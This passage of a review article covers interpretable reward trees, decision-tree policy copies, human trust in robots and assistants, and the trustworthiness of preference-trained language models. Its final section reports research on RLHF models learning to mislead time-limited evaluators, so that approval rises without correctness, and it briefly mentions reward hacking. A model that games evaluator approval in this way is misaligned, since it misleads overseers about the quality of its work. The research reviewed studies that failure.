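- *Follow*: turn onto the other jet's straight path and stay on it.
- *Chase*: keep a randomly turning jet in sight and at the right distance, without dropping below a safe altitude.
- *Land*: approach a runway, where the other jet marks the ideal landing position.

A flight lasts at most 25 steps of about one second. Engineers with aerospace experience helped to choose 30 features that describe each step, such as altitude, roll and distance to the other jet. The tree grows from comparisons of whole flights:

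1. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the comparisons into one score per flight.
2. The algorithm divides each flight's score equally among its steps. Each endpoint of the tree, or *leaf*, gets the average score of the steps that fall into it.
3. Starting from a single leaf, the algorithm tries every feature and every threshold, and adds the question that leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted. It repeats this until no single question helps or the tree has 100 leaves.
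4. It then removes questions one at a time, and keeps the version with the best balance between few errors and few leaves.

Suppose three flights of 20 steps each score −10, −20 and −60, or −0.5, −1 and −3 per step. If a leaf contains four steps from the first flight, two from the second and three from the third, its reward is (4 × −0.5 + 2 × −1 + 3 × −3) / 9, or about −1.44. This is a crude way to assign credit, because a bad moment in a good flight counts as good, but Bewley and colleagues found it more robust than several complicated alternatives.

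After each of the agent's flights, the algorithm collects comparisons between that flight and randomly chosen earlier ones, then grows a new tree from scratch. This tree supplies the reward for the next flight. The main experiments used 200 flights and 1,000 comparisons, and produced trees with about 20 leaves.

### Reading one branch

Although the paper's full title ends with "from Human Feedback", a synthetic oracle compared these flights instead of pilots, using a formula that the researchers had written for each task. They say that collecting enough comparisons from pilots would have been costly and hard to organise. The experiments can therefore show whether a tree recovers a known formula, but not whether it captures a pilot's expertise.

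In Chase, the oracle's formula was

reward = −(|distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × roll + 100 if altitude is below 50).

The best tree for this task had 17 leaves. One of its branches gives a low reward when the altitude is below 50, and a reader can trace that reward back to the comparisons behind it. The leaf contains 30 steps from four flights. In 49 comparisons between one of those flights and a flight that passed through the neighbouring leaf, the oracle rejected the low flight every time. The agent trained on this tree dropped below the altitude limit in eight of 500 test flights.

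The tree can also explain the score of a single flight. In one flight, the reward rose over the first 16 steps as the agent closed in on the other jet, then fell sharply when the agent dropped below an altitude of 50. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trainee pilots could use such explanations to study their own flying.

Reading the tree also exposed its mistakes. The ideal distance was 20, but the tree's smallest distance threshold was 43.3, so no distance test separated a jet 40 away from one 20 away. One leaf also gave a high reward for being more than 73 away, because its only step came from the eighth-best flight and shared the credit for it.

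The researchers had written the formula, so they could check the tree against it. With real pilots there would be no formula, so a reader would have to judge the tree from knowledge of flying. A rule that rewards being far from the target would probably stand out, but a missing rule would be easier to overlook.

### The cost of a readable reward

The next table shows how much performance an agent lost by using a learned reward instead of the oracle's formula. A loss of 0% means it did as well as with the formula, and 100% means it did no better than random flying. Each figure is the median of ten runs. The older trees used questions that grouped steps from similarly scored flights, rather than questions chosen by counting wrong predictions.

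| Task | Neural reward model | Reward tree | Older reward tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.0% | 12.0% | 28.4% |
| Chase | −3.0% | 4.0% | 12.6% |
| Land | 1.4% | 5.0% | 6.2% |

The neural model did best in all three tasks, though the tree came close in Chase and Land. The negative figure means agents did slightly better with the learned reward than with the formula itself, as some of Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots did.

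The tree did worst in Follow, which had the simplest formula. The true reward there rises steadily as the agent gets closer, but a tree gives the same reward everywhere within a leaf, so small improvements often don't raise the reward. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap narrows as the true reward becomes more complicated, but three tasks are too few to establish this.

In Follow and Land, the trees predicted the oracle's comparisons more accurately than the neural models did, but the agents trained on the trees flew worse. Predicting preferences more accurately therefore does not always make a reward model better for training agents.

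Performance didn't drop much when the method used only a quarter of the comparisons or a quarter of the flights, and it got significantly worse only when the oracle was wrong more than about 20% of the time. The trees also still worked well when the oracle gave more weight to the end of each flight. Pilots could cause other problems, for example by disagreeing with one another or caring about something that none of the 30 features describes.

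### Trees grown from people's comparisons

In an earlier study of reward trees, *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2021) asked 62 people to compare recorded behaviour in four simple tasks. They collected about 600 comparisons per task, roughly an hour of human time. The resulting agents learned to balance a pole and land a spacecraft almost as well as agents trained on an oracle's comparisons, but failed to learn a maze task and a driving task in which a car had to reach a goal.

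The driving tree showed what had gone wrong. It gave its highest reward for reaching the goal, but it also penalised the car for leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead and gave some reward for facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, and in most of the successful recordings the goal was on that side, so the car had driven straight ahead. People preferred those recordings because the car reached the goal, but the algorithm also gave credit for driving straight. A neural reward model could make the same mistake, and it would be much harder to find.

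In another experiment, one person gave feedback while the agent was learning to land the spacecraft. The first tree rewarded the agent for being near the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. Bewley and Lecue then spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training. The new tree penalised fast descents, and the agent landed softly. The tree made the first failure easy to explain, but the person helped fix it by continuing to judge the agent's behaviour as it changed. Continuing feedback similarly prevented lasting reward hacking in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments.

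The researchers who designed the method read these trees themselves. They didn't test whether the participants, or anyone else, could find the same faults.

### Does a readable reward explain the agent?

A person who understands the reward may still not understand the policy. The aircraft agent uses five neural networks to predict how the jet will move. At every step it evaluates sequences of ten actions, takes the first action of the most promising one, and plans again. The reward tree can show why a flight earned a low reward, but not why the agent predicted that a left turn would earn more than a right turn.

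The driving task shows how large this gap can be. Two attempts near the end of training both ranked in the top tenth by learned reward, but in one the car went to the goal, and in the other it drove straight ahead although the goal was behind it. Both behaviours earned reward, and a reader couldn't tell from the tree alone which one the agent would choose. Bewley and Lecue learned more by plotting how often the agent visited each leaf during training. The agent had quickly learned to avoid the penalties for leaving the corridor, and after that it seldom explored enough to find the larger reward.

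Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) propose a partial answer in *Reward Learning with Trees*, an earlier version of the aircraft study. An agent that plans in effect chooses between routes through the leaves of the tree. It could therefore explain a left turn by listing the leaves it expected to pass through and comparing them with those on the route to the right, which might include the one for flying too low. They left this and a test using real human preferences for future work. Such an explanation would still depend on the neural networks' predictions, though people could check those against what the aircraft actually did. It would also require an agent that plans explicitly, and the agents in the 2021 study did not.

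### Can people follow a simplified policy?

Another approach is to make a readable copy of the policy. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, trained agents on Ms. Pac-Man and two other games using the games' own rewards, without human feedback. They recorded what each agent did over 1,000 games and trained a decision tree to choose the same actions. In Ms. Pac-Man, the tree that copied their main agent scored almost the same as the agent.

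A tree that copies an agent's choices can mislead in a way that a reward tree cannot, since the agent in the aircraft study receives its reward from the tree. In a spacecraft-landing game, a copy made by Qian and colleagues chose the same action as the agent in 78% of situations but earned only 45.6% of the agent's score, so the few choices that differed evidently mattered a great deal.

The Ms. Pac-Man tree is also hard to interpret. A neural network first compresses the screen into 16 numbers, and a decision tree uses those numbers to choose an action. One path checks in turn whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, and ends at action 7. Anyone can follow the path, but the features have no stated meaning, such as the distance to a ghost. Beckh and colleagues had warned that even a simple model is hard to interpret when it is built on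 such features.

Qian and colleagues tested the tree on 50 people. Each participant answered four questions about which action the tree would choose in a given state, then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The researchers conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust, but they report accuracy, response times and trust ratings only in charts.

The design supports a narrower conclusion. Participants predicted the tree's actions, not the original agent's, so a correct answer shows only that someone can compare numbers with thresholds. The study had no comparison group that saw a different explanation or no explanation. The questions also don't match the published tree they are supposedly based on. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree begins with feature 13. Participants may have seen a different version.

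### Using feedback to improve explanations

People can also give feedback on a model's explanations. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (Li, Netzorg and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to ProtoPNet, a neural network that identifies bird species. ProtoPNet bases its answer on how closely parts of a photograph resemble *prototypes*, small patches from its training images. Its explanation is a set of matches, such as a wing in the photograph with a wing in a training image. Some prototypes show the background instead of the bird, or match a head in one photograph and a wing in another.

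Crowd workers rated 700 pairings of a photograph and a prototype from 1 to 5, based on how much of the area highlighted by the prototype lay on the bird. They could adjust the rating by a point depending on how characteristic that part of the bird was. Li and colleagues compared 500 of these ratings with one another and trained a reward model on the roughly 49,000 resulting comparisons. The model picked the higher-rated pairing 90% of the time on ratings it had not seen.

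They then improved the prototypes in three steps. First, they moved prototypes with low predicted rewards towards similar patches with higher ones. Next, they replaced the worst prototypes with randomly chosen patches that met a minimum reward. Finally, they retrained the whole network to use the new prototypes. The method takes its reward model from RLHF but uses no RL algorithm.

Across six versions of the network, average accuracy fell from 78.4% to 57.5% after the first two steps, then rose to 79.6% after retraining. One version ended slightly less accurate than it began. The average predicted reward rose from 0.47 to 0.60, but this is weak evidence of better explanations because the method selects prototypes by that score. A separate measure of how well the highlighted areas fall on the bird rose from 73.2 to 86.8, which suggests that the prototypes did improve.

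Because ProtoPNet uses its prototypes to reach an answer, changing them changes the decision as well as the explanation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model trained on people's ratings might penalise texture or contrast that looks meaningless to a person but may be useful to the network. They did not test whether the new prototypes helped anyone predict the network's answers or notice its mistakes.

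## Trust measured in people who teach or use these systems

A person can understand a system without trusting it, or the reverse. *Trust* is an attitude. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) uses Lee and See's definition of trust as a person's belief that an agent will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. *Reliance* is behaviour, meaning how far the person follows the system's advice or leaves it to work alone. *Trustworthiness* is a property of the system, meaning that it deserves trust. A passenger who feels safe in a self-driving car trusts it, and a driver who stops watching the road relies on it. The car is trustworthy if it does brake for pedestrians.

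Researchers don't always distinguish trust from reliance. *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as the willingness to accept and rely on an AI system's suggestions, which is close to reliance. But people may rely on a system they distrust if they have no alternative, and may ignore one they trust if the task is easy to do alone.

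### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Most studies measure trust with a questionnaire. In the Trust in Automation questionnaire, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I trust the AI" and "The AI works reliably". Muir's questionnaire has nine questions, answered on sliders from 0 to 100. With the Trust Perception Scale, people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, be dependable, malfunction or follow directions. Their scores therefore partly reflect how well they expect it to perform. Asking a single question after every trial shows how trust rises and falls, but it interrupts the task.

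Researchers can measure reliance by counting how often people accept a recommendation or let a robot carry on. But people who accept a recommendation might have made the same choice without it, so some researchers count how often people agree with wrong answers.

Mangalindan and colleagues asked the people supervising a robot how much they trusted it and how much they relied on it, both from 0 to 10. The typical answers fitted the line

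reliance = 0.63 × trust + 3.27.

The lowest trust rating anyone gave was 3, which corresponds to a reliance of about 5.2. Even people with little trust said they relied on the robot a fair amount, though their reliance was self-reported rather than observed.

High trust is desirable only if the system is trustworthy. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches the system's actual accuracy. People will accept bad advice if they trust the system too much and reject good advice if they trust it too little. A simple test is to ask people how accurate the system is and compare their estimates with the truth.

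### When correcting a system lowers trust in it

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, tested whether giving feedback changes how people see a system. They expected feedback to raise trust if the system then improved, and to lower it otherwise. In earlier studies of human teams, people trusted a leader more when the leader considered their input and less when the leader ignored it.

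Honeycutt and colleagues recruited 157 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and kept the 153 who judged the images accurately enough. Each person reviewed 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. The researchers had placed boxes on the photographs by hand, including the mistaken ones, and presented them as a computer's attempts to find human faces. The study used no RL agent or other learning system, and nothing the participants did affected the next round.

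Some participants corrected the system's mistakes by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones. The researchers told them the system would learn from their corrections, and added a 45-second pause between rounds to make this believable. The others only marked each result as correct or incorrect, and thought their answers would go to the researchers at the end. In both groups, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest, but everyone saw 18 errors in total.

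After each round, participants estimated the system's accuracy. At the end, they rated three statements on a seven-point scale: that the system performs reliably, that its outputs are as good as a highly competent person's, and that what it does is easy to follow.

The people who made corrections trusted the system less (p < 0.01). Making corrections accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust, a modest effect equivalent to a gap of roughly 0.45 standard deviations between the groups. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who made no corrections would report more trust than one who did about 62% of the time. The people who made corrections also gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy (p < 0.01, 3.5% of the variation).

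Honeycutt and colleagues found no sign that improvement cancelled the effect. People who saw accuracy rise noticed it, rating the change 1.4 standard deviations more positively than those who saw accuracy stay level. Yet trust did not differ significantly between rising, level and falling accuracy. This makes more sense if people were judging the whole session, in which overall accuracy was 80% for everyone, than if they were predicting what the system would do next. Its latest score was 90% for some people and 70% for others, so their predictions would probably have differed.

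Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a system's errors makes people remember them better, because correcting a wrong result took more effort than agreeing with a right one. Participants may also have found making corrections annoying.

The lower trust could have other explanations. The people who made corrections also had to wait through the pauses, and only they believed that the system was learning, so they may have expected more from it. A third group that made corrections without expecting the system to learn would have helped to separate these causes. Lower trust is also not necessarily worse. If the people who made no corrections overestimated the system's accuracy, making corrections could have brought the others closer to the truth.

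The explanation about memory could also apply to people who train RL agents, because much of their work is responding to mistakes. Most of the labels in FRESH were "bad", and HIL-SERL's operators stepped in when the robot went wrong. But those agents learned from the feedback, so an experiment with a face detector that never learned is weak evidence about how their trainers felt.

The setting was also unusual in requiring feedback on every image. Honeycutt and colleagues note that feedback is optional in many real systems, which might affect trust differently. They also cite a 2018 finding that people are more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output. Both findings could be true of the same system, since the 2018 finding concerns reliance rather than trust.

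### Teaching a robot that responds

In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) report that people's trust in a robot recovers and grows when they teach it interactively, even if it learns imperfectly. Two earlier investigations had disagreed, and Chi and Malle describe their studies as the first to test directly whether interactive teaching causes this change in trust.

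Honeycutt and colleagues' result may differ because participants who drew a box around a missed face never saw the system try the same photograph again, whereas someone who teaches a robot interactively can give a lesson, watch the next attempt and try again. Seeing one's lessons take effect may matter, but the face detector experiment only partly supports this idea. Among the people who made corrections, those who saw accuracy rise were more convinced that the system used their input correctly than those who saw it stay level (0.73 standard deviations, p < 0.05), but they did not trust the system significantly more.

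Trust also affects how people teach. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, found that people switch between telling a robot what to do and evaluating what it has done. Their choice depends on the robot's recent performance, its overall progress and whether their trust in it is growing or shrinking. MacGlashan and colleagues had already shown, using a virtual dog, that people rate the same step differently depending on what they have seen the learner do. If a loss of trust makes a teacher stop rating and start instructing, an agent that can learn only from ratings will get less feedback when it needs more.

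In a doctoral thesis on teachable robots, Tarakli (2026) used RL to let primary school pupils teach a robot by rating its answers. The pupils were more engaged than when practising alone, and some of them remembered more of the material. Tarakli studied trust separately, in a controlled study of how being involved in teaching a robot affects people's trust in it and their sense of owning it.

### A robot that adopts its user's priorities

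People can also teach a system unintentionally, through their choices. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested a simulated robot that learned its users' priorities from those choices. In each mission, a student at the University of Michigan guided a soldier through 40 sites, 23 of which contained a threat. At each site, the robot recommended whether to send in an armoured vehicle for protection, and the student decided. Using the vehicle took about 15 seconds. Meeting a threat without it reduced the soldier's health by 5 points.

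The robot describes a person's priorities with a single weight, w, between 0 and 1:

reward = −w × health lost − (1 − w) × time lost.

It starts with a range of possible weights and updates their probabilities after every choice. This is a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works out a reward from someone's behaviour.

The calculation has to allow for trust, because a student may follow a recommendation without agreeing with it. Let t be the student's trust, from 0 to 1, and let p be the probability that someone with a given weight would choose the recommended action unaided. The model assumes that

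- the student follows the recommendation with probability t + (1 − t)p;
- the student rejects it with probability (1 − t)(1 − p).

Suppose t is 0.5 and the robot recommends going in without the vehicle. Without advice, a cautious student would choose this 10% of the time, and a hasty one 80% of the time. The cautious student rejects the advice with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the hasty one with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so a rejection favours the cautious weight by 4.5 to 1. The probabilities of following the advice are 0.55 and 0.90, which favour the hasty weight by only 1.6 to 1. Rejections are more informative here because trust can lead either student to follow the advice but never to reject it.

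Each of the 24 students completed three missions, one with each version of the robot. One version never learned the student's weight. The second learned it but used it only to predict what the student would do. The third adopted the student's weight as its own when making recommendations.

| Average result | No learning | Learned, not adopted | Learned and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after each site (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
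| Trust at the end (0–1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Muir's questionnaire (0–100) | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Although the group was small, the robot that adopted the student's weight scored higher for trust on Muir's questionnaire than each of the others (p < 0.001). Team performance, which combined the remaining health and time according to each student's stated priorities, did not differ significantly between the robots.

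Bhat and colleagues found that the students made very similar decisions whichever robot advised them. The students followed the third robot's advice more often, but it had learned to recommend what they would have done anyway, so the higher rate doesn't show that they relied on it more. The students also trusted the third robot more and reported a lower workload with it, although it did not measurably improve the outcome.

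Bhat and colleagues warn that a person's priorities may not be the best ones for the task. They expect matching those priorities to help mainly when the robot starts with a poor guess about its user and the risk is high. In their simulations, a mismatch did little harm to trust when threats were rare. Even with perfectly matched priorities, trust was generally low when the simulated person and robot were both extremely cautious, because the robot kept recommending protection and the person judged each recommendation by what happened at the site.

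### Mixed ratings for a fine-tuned assistant

Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration Through Off-Policy Evaluation*, measured trust in an assistant trained by RL. In a NASA simulation, 19 participants had to track a target, watch gauges and warning lights, manage fuel levels and respond to radio instructions at the same time. The assistant could take over one task at a time.

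The researchers compared three versions of the assistant. One followed fixed rules. Another learned by RL from recordings of nine people in an earlier study, including their heart rate and breathing. The third started from the second and kept training on data from its user. The researchers wrote the reward function themselves, and nobody rated or compared the assistant's actions. The study tests whether people trust an RL agent that adapts to them, but not whether they trust one that learned from human judgements.

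Participants used the rule-based assistant in one session and one of the two RL assistants in another, so only about half of them rated each RL assistant. The ratings in the table are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question or statement | Rules | RL | Fine-tuned RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of trust, during the session | 3.04 | 3.54 | 3.20 |
| "The AI works reliably" | 3.52 | 3.11 | 3.90 |
| "I can rely on the AI" | 3.42 | 3.66 | 4.00 |
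| "I trust the AI" | 3.42 | 3.33 | 3.40 |
| "Automated systems (AI's) generally work well" | 3.73 | 3.66 | 4.00 |

During the sessions, people gave the ordinary RL assistant the highest trust ratings. Afterwards, the fine-tuned assistant did better on most statements in the Trust in Automation questionnaire, but the three assistants scored almost the same on the most direct statement, "I trust the AI". Singh and colleagues conclude in one place that fine-tuning increases trust, and in another that the ordinary RL assistant did better than the fine-tuned one on trust.

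The paper reports no significance tests for the questionnaire, and with about ten people in each group, many of these differences could be due to chance. People who used the fine-tuned assistant also thought better of automated systems in general (last row), so they may have been more trusting to begin with.

The ratings did not closely follow performance either. The fine-tuned assistant scored highest for reliability, but its users had a failure rate of 26.6% when watching the gauges and lights, compared with 15.6% for users of the ordinary RL assistant. Its users did better with radio instructions, with a failure rate of 18.1% compared with 25.5% for the ordinary RL group.

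### A robot that asks for help

Mangalindan and colleagues studied when a robot should ask its supervisor for help. Their simulated robot collected objects from grocery shelves while a person watched on video. It could try to pick up an object itself or ask the person to do it with a joystick. The person could interrupt an attempt that looked likely to fail. In the first experiment, the robot succeeded in 97% of its easy attempts and 75% of its hard ones, where obstacles blocked the direct path.

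The researchers first fitted a model of trust to the behaviour of 33 people, who each completed 71 trials. In the model, trust is a hidden state that is either high or low. In hard trials, people with high trust let the robot continue 94% of the time, compared with 43% for people with low trust. In easy trials, almost everyone let it continue. The model's estimates of trust rose with the participants' own ratings, which is some evidence that the hidden state represents trust.

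The team earned 3 points if the robot succeeded alone and lost 4 if it failed. It earned 1 point if the robot asked for help and nothing if the person interrupted. An uninterrupted hard attempt was therefore worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Allowing for interruptions gives

- high trust: 0.94 × 1.25 = 1.18 points;
- low trust: 0.43 × 1.25 = 0.54 points.

Asking for help always earns 1 point, so the robot should try a hard object alone if trust is high and ask for help if trust is low. The two choices are equally good when the probability of high trust is about 0.73.

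Mangalindan and colleagues computed a policy with this same threshold, using a method that also accounts for later trials. They describe its requests for help as a way to build trust, but the immediate points are enough to explain the requests. The evidence that asking for help builds trust is weak. In the model, a request in a hard trial turns low trust into high trust with an estimated probability of 0.13, with an uncertainty of 0.17.

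Another 18 people then worked with a robot that followed this policy and with one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the first robot and 69 with the second (p = 0.0007). Participants' average trust, measured with a 14-question version of the Trust Perception Scale, was 44 before the experiment, 44.9 after they worked with the robot that never asked for help, and 50.7 after they worked with the one that did. The difference in trust between the two robots was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.034), but the rise from 44 to 50.7 fell just short (p = 0.055). Neither trust result would be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.017.

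The questions may also have favoured the robot that asked for help. Two of the 14 concern how often the robot will provide feedback and communicate with people, and a request for help is a form of communication. The researchers also subtracted the answers to three negative questions, so the highest possible score was about 79, not 100.

Human behaviour influenced this robot's policy through the model of trust, but human feedback did not teach the robot to pick up objects. The evidence for improved team performance is stronger than the evidence for improved trust.

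### A "trustworthy" car that nobody rated

In *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024) use "trustworthy" to describe a guarantee about performance. They trained a simulated car with Physics-enhanced Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback (PE-RLHF). The feedback comes from a person who takes over when the car drives badly. Because this person may be tired, distracted or a poor driver, the method also draws prior knowledge from two standard traffic models that calculate when a car should speed up, brake or change lanes.

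When the person takes over, neural networks estimate the values of the person's action and the action the traffic models recommend. The car takes the action with the higher estimate and learns to prefer that action to its own choice. For example, a person might steer around a roadblock, which the traffic models handle badly, and then drift towards the edge of the road. At that point, the traffic models' action should get the higher estimate and replace the person's.

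Huang and colleagues use "trustworthy" to mean that the car should perform at least as well as the traffic models alone, no matter how poor the human feedback is. They argue mathematically that choosing the better of the two actions gives an expected total reward at least as high as following the traffic models alone.

This guarantee depends on the neural networks estimating the values correctly. It applies to the mixture of human and traffic-model actions that the car learns from, whereas the car drives by itself in the tests. The performance floor is also low, since the traffic models alone reached the destination in only 31% of test drives, compared with 85% for the trained car.

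A minimum reward also doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety. HACO, an earlier method that learns from human takeovers without traffic models, earned an average reward of 341, far above the traffic models' 206. But it spent an average of 1.45 time steps per drive in collisions, compared with 0.49 for the traffic models. The PE-RLHF car earned 391 and averaged 0.47 time steps in collisions, so it was about as safe as the traffic models and much more likely to reach its destination.

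The test results are better evidence of trustworthiness than the proof. Without the traffic models, PE-RLHF reached the destination 73% of the time, with a collision cost of 1.48. With the traffic models and an amateur trainer, who had spent less than an hour in the simulator, it reached the destination 83% of the time, with a collision cost of 0.77. HACO with an amateur trainer had a success rate of 75% and a collision cost of 1.88. Late in training, PE-RLHF almost never chose the amateur's action over the traffic models', but it chose the experienced trainer's in 60% to 70% of takeovers. Huang and colleagues say they ran these additional comparisons only once.

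These experiments measure how well the system performs, not whether its users trust it. Huang and colleagues cite public doubts about self-driving cars as a reason for their work, but none of their six measures of driving involves asking people whether they would trust the car. Passengers might well disagree about that, because the car overtook other vehicles in the tests, which the more cautious traffic models never did.

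## Trustworthiness tests of language models trained on preferences

A language model can please its raters and still repeat falsehoods or reveal a phone number it was told to keep secret. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) therefore tested models directly instead of asking people how much they trusted them. They measured five aspects of trustworthiness in four models that had only learned to predict text, then trained the models on human preferences and measured again.

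Three of the models came from the Pythia family, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights, and the fourth was Llama-7B. The preferences came from a public Anthropic dataset known as HH, for "helpfulness and harmlessness". Li and colleagues used about 100,000 of its examples, each with a conversation and two responses written by a language model, one that a person had chosen and one the person had rejected.

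Each model first learned to imitate the chosen responses. One copy then trained with PPO, an RL algorithm, against a reward model that predicted people's choices correctly 69% of the time. Another copy trained with DPO, a newer method that learns from the comparisons without a reward model.

### Five tests

- *Toxicity*: the model completed about 1,200 sentences that tend to draw out offensive text, five times each. A commercial toxicity detector scored the results from 0 to 1, and only the worst of the five counted.
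- *Stereotypical bias*: the model said whether it agreed with 1,152 prejudiced statements about 24 groups of people. The score is the share of "yes" answers.
- *Machine ethics*: the model read 983 descriptions of wrong actions, such as peeking at another student's exam, and said whether each was morally wrong. The score is the share of wrongs it missed.
- *Truthfulness*: the model picked one of four or five answers to each of 817 questions. The score is its accuracy.
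- *Privacy*: the model received personal details and an instruction to keep them private, followed by a request to reveal them. The score is how often it did so over 1,800 prompts.

The changes below are averages over the four models and both training methods, except where the table separates PPO from DPO.

| Test | Change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Negligible | – |
| Stereotypical bias | Up 150%, from under 0.4 to over 0.8 | Imitation |
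| Machine ethics | Missed wrongs down 31%, from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | Both stages |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy down 25% | Imitation |
| Privacy | Leaks up 12% | PPO and DPO |

Most of the rise in bias and the fall in truthfulness happened while the models were learning to imitate responses people had chosen, before RL trained them on comparisons. The two stages had opposite effects on toxicity. Imitation taught the models some toxic language, because 5.7% of the chosen responses were highly toxic. The comparisons then taught them to use less of it, because the share was higher among rejected responses, at 8.6%.

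The models may have simply learned to say "yes" more often, which would explain both the largest decline, on the bias test, and the only improvement, on the ethics test. Both tests asked for a "yes" or "no", and "yes" counted as prejudice on the bias test but as the right answer on the ethics test. Li and colleagues suggest that the models became more prejudiced because helpfulness data teaches them to agree with users, but they don't consider this explanation for the ethics result. Their ethics test included only wrong actions, so it can't show whether the models also began to condemn harmless ones.

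The privacy test also differs somewhat from real use. In the published example, the user supplies four people's phone numbers and then asks for one of them, so a model that answers violates an instruction but reveals only information the user already had.

### Tracing a change to training examples

An *influence function* estimates, from the finished model, how much each training example contributed to a change. Li and colleagues could in principle have measured this directly by removing one example, retraining the model and testing it again, but doing so 100,000 times would take far too much computation.

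The method relies on *gradients*. A gradient is a list with one number for each weight in the model, showing how much the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. In simplified form, the steps are:

1. Compute the gradient for the model's answers on a test, such as the one for bias.
2. Compute the gradient for a single training example.
3. Multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A positive total means that training on the example also pushes the model towards those test answers.
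4. Repeat this for every example, then divide all the totals by the largest one, ignoring its sign, so that the scores lie between −1 and 1.

Suppose a model has two weights and the test gradient is (2, −1). An example with the gradient (3, −1) gets a total of 6 + 1 = 7, and one with (−1, 2) gets −2 − 2 = −4. Dividing both totals by 7 gives scores of 1 and −0.57, so the first example encouraged the behaviour and the second discouraged it.

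The full formula also allows for the way gradients change as the weights move:

influence = −(test gradient) × H⁻¹ × (training gradient).

H, the *Hessian*, is a table with a row and a column for every weight. The formula has a minus sign because it predicts the change in loss, and loss falls when an example helps. For the largest Pythia model, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so Li and colleagues used an approximation called DataInf that works through the model layer by layer. They also needed a loss for each training stage. Imitation and DPO have their own losses, but for PPO they traced the reward model instead of the language model. The PPO scores therefore show which comparisons shaped the reward, but don't directly show which ones changed the language model's behaviour.

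A low average score usually meant that a few examples accounted for most of the change. Li and colleagues also picked out examples that looked harmful to them, and the scores mostly matched their intuition. They suggest deleting such examples from the training data but don't report testing whether this helps. The theory behind influence functions assumes a convex loss, one with a single valley. Li and colleagues say their losses are convex, but this is true only with respect to the models' outputs, not the billions of weights that produce them.

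### How far the results extend

None of the models had more than 7 billion weights. Li and colleagues expect larger models to behave similarly because earlier research found that larger models are not inherently more trustworthy. However, that research did not isolate the effect of preference training.

A second limit is that the preference data was not collected to teach privacy or truthfulness, whereas some developers add their own safety labels. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) describes filling such a gap by adding synthetic comparisons about privacy to the usual helpfulness and harmlessness data.

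Newer training methods can cause similar problems without using human preferences. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) examines models trained by RL to reason. Their toxicity on ordinary prompts rose from 13.46% to 20.89%, and their stereotyping increased more than it did in models trained by imitation. A possible shared cause is that neither preference training nor RL for reasoning rewarded the qualities that got worse.

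### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Developers often have no answer key and must rely on people's approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether approval still indicates merit when people have limited time to check. They used two tasks that do have answer keys:

- *Question answering*: a model with 7 billion weights chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct.
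- *Programming*: another model of the same size wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run their own tests.

The evaluators judged answers from before and after RL without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts. For question answering, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. The general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' responses, and the task-specific one was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. The programming reward involved no human feedback. Students in a pilot had written only a few simple tests for each program, so Wen and colleagues imitated this testing by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

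| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

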